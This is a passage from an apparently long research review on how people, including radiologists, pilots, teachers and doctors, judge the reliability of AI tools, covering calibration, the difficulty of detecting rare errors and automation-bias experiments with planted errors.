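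One rival rule predicted average beliefs much better, capturing 91% of the predictable variation while the log-odds formula captured 42%. Under this rule, people who already agree with the recommendation keep their estimate, and people who disagree move 56% of the way to even odds. Someone who starts at 1% and reads "More likely Over 21" would go to 28%, whereas Bayes' rule, with the two judgments treated as independent, gives just under 3%. Individuals varied, and the log-odds formula described about a third of them better than a more flexible version of the rival did. The participants were also lay people reading a verbal verdict, while the radiologists saw a probability. But Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive signs of a similar pattern, so the estimates of b and d probably deserve some caution.

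Without data on outcomes, we can't tell whether a change of mind was justified. If the person's evidence and the tool's can be related in any way, Bayes' rule can justify a move from almost any starting estimate to almost any other. The doctor who goes from 25% to 75% would be right if, among patients who look like this one, the output were nine times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, but checking this requires a record of such patients.

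### Why rare errors are hard to learn

Could the doctor build up that record on the job? Even the simplest part of it, the overall error rate, takes a long time to learn. Suppose 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong. She checks a random tenth of them and recognises every error she checks. In 100 cases she makes ten checks, and the chance that all ten outputs are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

About four in five doctors would therefore see no error. Ten checks without an error are weak evidence that the tool is reliable, since a tool that was wrong a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. After 1,000 cases and 100 checks, 13% of doctors would still not have seen an error.

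To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, she needs enough checks without an error that a tool with a 1% error rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. That takes about 300 checks, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If she checks one case in ten, 300 checks take 3,000 cases. Even a good tool may well produce an error in that many checks. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing all 300, and after one error she needs still more checks.

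Drug researchers face the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. A tool's subgroups are kinds of case. If a tenth of the doctor's images come from a portable scanner, she needs 300 clean checks on those images alone. At her rate of checking, that takes 30,000 cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. A doctor who recognises only three-quarters of the errors in the cases she checks needs about 400 clean checks instead of 300.

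Doctors are also unlikely to check outputs at random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the doctor's first impression contains the same mistake in ten of those cases. She checks only the 50 outputs that disagree with her first impression and finds ten errors. She could conclude that the tool is wrong 20% of the time, based on the outputs she checked, or 1% of the time, based on all the outputs she saw. The true figure is 2%. Checking more outputs this way will never reveal the errors she shares with the tool.

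The count of clean checks restarts after each update, because checks of an old version are weak evidence about the new one. A doctor who uses the tool on 20 images a day and checks two of them needs 150 working days to reach 300 checks. If the supplier updates the tool every three months, she never reaches 300. People may also misjudge whether a change made the tool better or worse. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people who gave a system corrections on a task with objectively right answers came to trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it had improved.

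This arithmetic assumes that checking an output reveals the truth, but often it can't. Agarwal and colleagues note that only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. When a definitive test exists, whether a patient gets it often depends on the radiologist's report, so outcome data are scarcest for the patients everyone thought were healthy.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how people's reliance on a tool changes when they don't learn whether it was right. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model told to argue for particular answers. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong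 persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues regard the two models as equally persuasive in that case.

The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got 47% right when choosing between two options, so participants could rarely have spotted a wrong answer by themselves. An expert working in her own subject would catch many more of a model's errors on her own.

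## Laboratory experiments on judging one's own knowledge and a machine's

An expert who checks a tool's answer needs to know her subject and the limits of her own knowledge. One way to test whether people know those limits is to have them rate their understanding of something and then explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, in which Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and later rated themselves again, usually lower. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

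In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked whether expertise protects people from this mistake. People with more education accurately judged their understanding of topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. A third experiment traced the error to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten. They were misjudging the field they had studied, so this isn't epistemic trespassing. But their expertise came from a degree, and a radiologist who reads X-rays every day has had much less chance to forget.

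People also claim to know things that don't exist, and Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* that they do this more when they think they know a lot about the subject. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms, three of them invented (one was "pre-rated stocks"). Those who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The pattern also appeared among 49 people whom the researchers had warned about made-up terms.

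A further experiment made some participants, chosen at random, feel knowledgeable about geography by giving them an easy quiz about famous American cities. They then claimed to know more non-existent places than people who had taken a hard quiz or no quiz.

In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that true experts are less likely to claim knowledge they don't have, while people who merely see themselves as experts are more likely to. Real expertise reduced overclaiming most among people who also rated themselves highly. A professional usually has real expertise and knows it, so she could overclaim more or less than an outsider, depending on which effect is larger.

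### Predicting what other people know

Experiments on how experts predict beginners' performance are a little closer to judging a tool, because both involve predicting the performance of someone or something else. Hinds (1999) studied predictions of how long beginners would take to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail on a mobile phone, then a fairly new device. People who already knew how to do the tasks underestimated the time, according to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses.

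Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tracked the problem as people learned. They took 131 students through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After each question, the student saw the right answer and estimated what share of other participants would know it without studying. In a separate sample of 100 students, an average of 44% knew each answer without studying.

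| Round | Student's own answers right | Estimate for others | Correlation between estimates and true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 53% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 81% | 55% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 88% | 57% | 0.49 |

As the students learned the answers, they overestimated other people more and became worse at telling which questions others would find hard. Both changes were small, considering that the students' own scores doubled.

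In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half the questions, and their overestimates grew only for that half. But they also ranked those questions by difficulty more accurately. Seeing the answer can help with ranking because an obscure answer suggests that the question is hard.

The effect seemed to disappear in a third experiment, where students didn't have to answer a question before estimating how many others could. They still learned the answers, but their estimates hardly changed from round to round. But when a fourth experiment, with 352 students, compared the two procedures directly, overestimates grew with study under both, though somewhat less when students estimated first. Those students also relied less on their own experience, yet they were no better at ranking the questions (the correlations were 0.47 and 0.48).

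Tullis and Feder conclude that people rank questions badly mainly because they lack good clues about what others know, rather than because they cling to their own experience. People could well misjudge tools for the same reason. Telling a doctor to ignore her own sense of which images are hard won't help much unless she gets a record of the tool's errors to use instead.

None of these experiments involved a tool. The students were also predicting people much like themselves, so their own experience was a reasonable starting point, which it may not be for predicting a machine.

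### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, got 82% of the problems right, while people got 67% right. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right.

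The researchers then paid other participants for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and another of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT would. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who fail a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants evidently expected ChatGPT to be different, but they still expected problems that are hard for people to be harder for it, with about half the effect.

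They also drew the wrong lessons from ChatGPT's results. When it failed a problem, they lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy for people, and when it succeeded, they raised them more if the problem was hard for people. This would be sensible when judging a person. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong students fail an easy problem 2% of the time and weak students 20%, a failure makes it 91% likely that the new student is weak. If the failure rates on a hard problem are 50% and 80%, a failure makes it only 62% likely. But if a machine's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, its failure on an easy problem needn't be stronger evidence of weakness than its failure on a hard one.

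How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how well a language model will do it. The guide works for people because they have so much in common. They learn arithmetic before calculus and can hold only a few numbers in mind at once, so someone who can't do a simple sum probably can't do a complicated one. Language models don't learn in that order, and they have different limits. They process text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes it awkward for them to count the letters in a word. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Developers can fix a failure like that, but the next model may have others that look just as odd.

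A machine can be very unlike a person and still be predictable. Calculators, an example from Anthis and colleagues, are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, and neither fact surprises anyone.

People have to generalise about language models from the few answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. Participants did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds. It predicted that people would revise their estimates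 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Some of these inferences seem reasonable but were wrong. People who saw a correct economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, a large model of the time, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

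Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched what each could do. Before they rescale it to run from 0 to 1, the score for a single question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user who weighs mistakes this way should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that cutoff is 50%, and GPT-4, the most capable model in the comparison, scored highest. With α = 99 the cutoff is 99%, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The highest score was 0.392, for a much smaller model called Alpaca.

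Vafa and colleagues conclude from this that larger models can inspire false confidence where mistakes do serious harm. The reversal seems less dramatic when the scores are converted back into confidence levels. With α = 99, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong, and both models' scores imply that people were on average a little over 60% confident about those questions. A user who insisted on 99% confidence would rarely have relied on either model. The beliefs in this comparison were also the small language model's predictions of what people would think, and people's expectations may have changed since, as Vafa and colleagues thought they might.

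More experience should help, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested how much. They picked one set of problems on which people beat ChatGPT by 78% to 66%, and another on which ChatGPT beat people by 66% to 23%. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then had to commit to one or the other for ten more problems of each kind. On average, the possible plans would give these results:

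| Plan | Right on 10 easy problems | Right on 10 hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Person for easy, AI for hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Of the 59 participants who met an AI with a name and a typing effect, 55% chose the best plan and 34% chose the AI for everything. Of the 58 whose AI the researchers described as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. So most people in both groups chose the best plan, and those who overused the AI lost only about one problem in 20. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that participants never fully learned an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses.

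Projection can also lead people to reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. A useless answer can be understandable, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone asks which one to buy, or baffling, such as advice on baby food in reply to the same question. Half the parents saw understandable mistakes and half saw baffling ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so many of the parents who turned it down were probably wrong to do so.

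Anthis and colleagues expected a similar reaction when people bid for the chance to use an AI after watching it make errors on diagrams, but didn't find it. Bids averaged 23 cents among people who had seen errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Answers to a general questionnaire about AI's usefulness did differ in the expected direction, so projection may have affected what people thought without much affecting what they would pay. The pattern of errors was also easy to spot, because the diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results before bidding.

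Apart from the parents, the participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public recruited online. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Dreyfuss and Raux compared experts in a subject with novices. A mathematician knows much better than most people which problems are hard for humans. If she assumes the same problems are hard for a machine, her predictions about it may be more precise but wrong. Or she may notice the machine making mistakes no student would make, and stop judging it as she would a student. The experiments can't show which is more common.

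### Confidence in the answer and in oneself

People who use a language model usually judge its answers after reading them, not before. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate these answers are. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes two gaps that they studied. The *calibration gap* is the difference between what models can answer correctly and what people think they can. The *discrimination gap* concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is 80% confident in every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time has the right confidence on average, but that confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

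The style of an answer affects both. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that longer explanations made Steyvers's 301 participants more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Wording that expresses uncertainty can help narrow the gaps, but it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the hedged answers are wrong more often than the others. If every answer came with the same warning, people would trust all of them less and still not know which to check.

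Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was removed. Feedback on people's answers reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had people use AI to answer logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test and estimate their own scores, with extra pay offered for accurate estimates. In the first of two studies, with 246 participants, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the norm, by Koch's account, and overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Programmers have similarly overestimated how much AI speeds up their work.

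Without AI, the people who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* reports the same pattern in medicine and explains that people often need the same knowledge to do a task and to notice that they have done it badly. Some of the effect is a statistical artefact, because extreme scores are partly luck, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that researchers disagree about how much. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, AI use flattened or removed the pattern, and stronger participants no longer judged their own performance more accurately than weaker ones. This would make sense if the answers came mostly from the model, because skill at logic would then predict the final score less well.

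According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, participants who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their results more. But they rated their own literacy, and Atir and colleagues' finance experiment shows how far such ratings can be from actual knowledge, so the result doesn't establish that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. Most participants also rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often pasted the question in and accepted the answer, which gave them few chances to find out where the model was weak.

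Does it matter whether people know how good they are? Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, had 732 people look at 160 photographs and give the probability that each person was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate on half the photographs. Nobody learned the right answers along the way. Caplin and colleagues measured each person's calibration on photographs without AI as

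C = −|average accuracy − average confidence|.

A perfect score is 0, and someone who is right 65% of the time but 75% confident on average scores −10 points. Almost 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average.

Access to the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. It helped weaker participants more, and among people of equal ability it helped the better-calibrated more. A one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration added about 1.4 points to the gain. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfidence hurt people more when the AI was right, and underconfidence hurt them more when it was wrong. Koch describes a similar result from *Knowing About Knowing*, in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore good advice.

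Caplin and colleagues assigned the AI at random, but they couldn't assign calibration, so well-calibrated people may have differed in other ways, most obviously by being better at the task. But calibration made no difference to accuracy among people who never saw the AI, and adding intelligence test scores to the analysis barely changed the result. The researchers estimated that the AI narrowed the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

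Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have done by copying it. The researchers had told them that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best, and that its probabilities were well calibrated. They had not said how accurate it was. Its accuracy would have put it in the top 6% of people working alone, but a participant who thought it was slightly above average had a fair reason to keep using her own judgment.

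## Experiments that plant errors in a tool's output

Researchers can test whether professionals catch a tool's mistakes by planting errors in its output. They take cases with known answers, attach wrong output to a few of them, and count how often the professionals accept it. Lyell and colleagues did this by giving medical students false drug alerts. Planting errors saves researchers from waiting a long time for a real tool to make enough of them.

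How often people follow a tool's wrong output can conflict with how reliable they think the tool is. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates who did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them what to press and when. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

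Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Yet on average they estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A researcher who had only asked for estimates would have concluded that the students trusted the aid too little, the opposite of what the error counts alone suggest.

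Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained more on the 88 events the aid handled properly than they lost on the other 12. Results from planted errors alone can therefore make a useful tool look harmful.

### When better evidence is in plain view

Professional pilots, who may take a simulated flight more seriously than students earning course credit do, made similar errors in simulated flights that Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported in 1998. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials.

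Aviation Today (2000) describes one of the planted errors, a false engine fire warning on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also reveal a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

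Pilots have gaps in their knowledge of how cockpit automation works, but they didn't need that knowledge here, because they knew the rule and what else to check. Their own answers contradicted the possible defense that ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing a healthy engine. It would help to know how many pilots shut down an engine when no computer reports a problem. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists, but it gives few details.

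Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This would make the mistake hard to learn from, because a pilot who remembers other signs of fire has no reason to think he relied on the warning alone. It also means that researchers can't safely treat pilots' accounts of their decisions as a record of what they checked.

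The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps feeling accountable makes people check, or perhaps careful people are more likely to say they feel accountable.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report a much larger experiment in which the right answer was even easier to see. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece an exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. Megalokonomou explains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that they wanted to test the usual reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

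A list marked each of the exercise's five answers as correct or incorrect. About half the teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was harsh. The others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was lenient. In each case, some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an automated grading system had. The researchers then calculated

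gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|.

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| The grade of 5 was | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was harsh, the AI label widened the gap between teachers' final grades and the fair grade by about 22%, or roughly a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The label mattered much less than the wrong grade. In all four conditions, teachers' final grades were well over a point away from the fair grade, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers.

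Some teachers may not have accepted that counting was the right way to grade. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said a grade should take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account. A teacher who thinks a struggling child should never get 2 out of 10 would leave a large gap in the lenient case whatever the label. This matters less for the comparison between labels, since it should affect both equally.

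Goulas and colleagues think the AI label mattered for harsh grades mainly because teachers saw a strict AI as competent, which they estimate accounts for about 73% of the effect. This explanation seems shaky because it requires teachers who saw the AI label to rate the grader's ability higher, but the paper also reports that teachers rated the human's ability higher for both harsh and lenient grades. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so the ratings could partly be justifications. When asked about AI in general, they were neutral on whether it could grade fairly and slightly unwilling to let it try. As with the students and the pilots, their stated doubts poorly predicted what they did.

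Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their diagnoses worsened about equally in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to follow advice.

### When checking takes skill

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

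Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the "moderately experienced" group had been reading mammograms for an average of little more than a year.

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
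| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop for the very experienced group surprised Dratsch, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal.

The 37-point difference in the last row is between experienced radiologists' accuracy with good advice (82.3%) and with bad advice. The study can't separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice, because nobody in it read mammograms without advice. If these five readers would have been right 65% of the time on their own, good advice would have raised their accuracy by about 17 points and bad advice would have lowered it by about 20. If they would have been right 80% of the time on their own, bad advice would account for almost the whole difference.

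When the suggestion was right, all three groups still gave a different category about one time in five. So the readers who accepted many wrong suggestions also overruled many right ones. They may have shown both over-reliance and incorrect self-reliance, two of the four outcomes described earlier, but we would need to know their first opinions to be sure.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

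Half the doctors had access to the chatbot's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were supposed to be subtle but serious, and a trained doctor should be able to identify them. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their top choice and sensible next steps, according to another registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

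Doctors with the unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9%, and doctors with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. These scores appear to cover all six cases, including three where both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group would have scored about 62% on the cases with errors. Even that lower score probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

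As with the mammograms, nobody worked without the tool, so some of the difference could be because good advice helped the first group. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice, even when they could choose whether to consult the model. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further remedy on doctors with AI training.

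People may be just as confident when a tool is wrong as when it is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism correctly 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40% of the time when it suggested the wrong one. They were slightly more confident with the aid than without it, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their confidence didn't vary with whether the aid was right.

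### What experience changed

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. Years of practice might have made them better at reading mammograms, or just more suspicious of software. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* pointed out that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection systems and might distrust AI as a result.

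The experienced group overruled slightly fewer of the right suggestions than the others did. If they had only been more suspicious of the tool, they would have overruled more. So they seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which looks like ordinary subject expertise. But the group had only five people, and they still went wrong on more than half of the images with bad suggestions.

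The inexperienced group had less knowledge with which to check the AI. They rated their own skill at a median of two out of ten and the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten. When the AI suggested a higher category than the correct one, their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 trainee radiologists, also found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the more senior of two training levels, although the small sample leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The trainees read written case descriptions and saw no images.

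An experiment on brain scans includes the comparison that the mammogram study lacks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans twice, once with an AI's findings and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and on some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as one. These are the results for the scans with false findings, with 30 readings per group each way:

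| Readers | Called the scan unremarkable without AI | Called it unremarkable with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without the AI, the three groups did about equally well. The false findings then changed many of the inexperienced readers' minds but left the very experienced readers' total unchanged. With so few readings, the study could easily have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers, but the difference between the groups is large.

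Experience seems to help less when the tool misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They had more experience than the veterans in the mammogram study, which, unlike this one, did not measure how well its readers did without AI.

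The readers had nothing on the screen to doubt, as with the missing drug alerts in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. But the brain-scan and breast-screening experiments involved different organs, tools and readers, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

Teaching experience made no significant difference in Goulas and colleagues' study. That isn't surprising, since the list already covered the part of the job that takes skill. The teachers only had to decide whether to overrule someone else's grade, and their average of 20 years in the classroom may have given them no particular advantage in that decision.

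Familiarity with technology didn't help either, and may have hurt. Among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, the AI label widened the gap on harsh grades by 0.49 points, while among those who rated it lower the effect was close to zero. The effect was also clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who taught humanities. Goulas and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges overlap for some of these comparisons, so it's safer to conclude only that confidence with technology gave no visible protection, not that it made teachers more deferential.

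### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

An experimenter knows which suggestions are wrong. The participant doesn't, and following a tool that is usually right is often sensible. Imagine a reader and a tool that disagree about a mammogram, where exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent. If the reader is right 60% of the time and the tool 90%, the chance that the tool is the one that's right is

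(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

The same calculation for other combinations gives:

| Reader's accuracy alone | If the tool is right 70% of the time | If the tool is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 86% |
| 80% | 37% | 69% |

Unless something in the image gives a reason not to, the weaker reader should follow the tool in both columns. The stronger reader should follow the 90% tool and overrule the 70% tool. Knowing how good the tool is therefore changes what the expert should do but not what the novice should do, so being good at the work doesn't reduce the need for tool knowledge.

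The AI system in Dratsch and colleagues' study was right on 70% of the 40 test images. If the accuracy figures apply to those images, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right overall and the very experienced readers about 71%. An inexperienced reader who copied every suggestion would have got 70%. So even with this many planted errors, following the AI too much doesn't fully explain the inexperienced readers' mistakes.

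The readers also had some reason to think the system was better than it was. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and a tool that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of doing that. A radiologist who recognised that all ten were right had reason to expect similar accuracy on the remaining images. Some of the trust that the researchers counted as bias was therefore a fair response to the evidence they had supplied.

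This defence is much weaker for Skitka's students. They knew that the gauges and map were always right, so whenever the aid contradicted them, the aid was wrong. The students could say only that checking took effort and that they also had to keep a target centred. The pilots could check five other indicators, and the teachers could check the list. These experiments are less like everyday medicine than the mammogram study is, but they give clearer evidence that people give a tool more weight than it deserves.

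The high error rates in these experiments are a further difficulty. Half the Pakistani doctors could consult six recommendations, three of which contained planted errors, and every teacher saw a wrong grade. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate for systems in clinical use. So is the rate in a 2026 breast-imaging experiment with six readers, in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers consider the experiment a demonstration of the effect's direction, not an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

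A lower error rate would reduce the total damage. The very experienced radiologists were right 37 percentage points less often with wrong suggestions than with right ones. If that difference stayed the same, a tool that was wrong on 30% of images would leave them 11 points less accurate than a perfect tool would, and a tool that was wrong on 2% would leave them less than one point less accurate. But the difference might change with the error rate. People who rarely see errors could well stop looking for them, and each error would then be more likely to get through. Or a better tool's errors might be stranger and easier to spot. An experiment with 12 errors in 40 images can't show which would happen.

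Inventing a tool's output also limits what kind of expertise can help participants catch errors. Goulas and colleagues did check that ChatGPT-4o made grading mistakes similar to the ones they planted. But Dratsch and colleagues' AI didn't exist, so no radiologist could have learned from using it that it was less reliable on, say, dense breast tissue, and the experienced readers had only their knowledge of mammograms to go on. A radiologist who had worked with a real tool might do better, because she knew where it tended to fail, or worse, because it had been right so often.

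## Experiments on how professionals use a tool's real advice

Researchers can show professionals everything a real tool produces, right and wrong, and compare their judgements with and without it. This lets them detect both when people accept wrong output and when they ignore good output. An experiment that counts only how often people accept wrong output would miss the second mistake.

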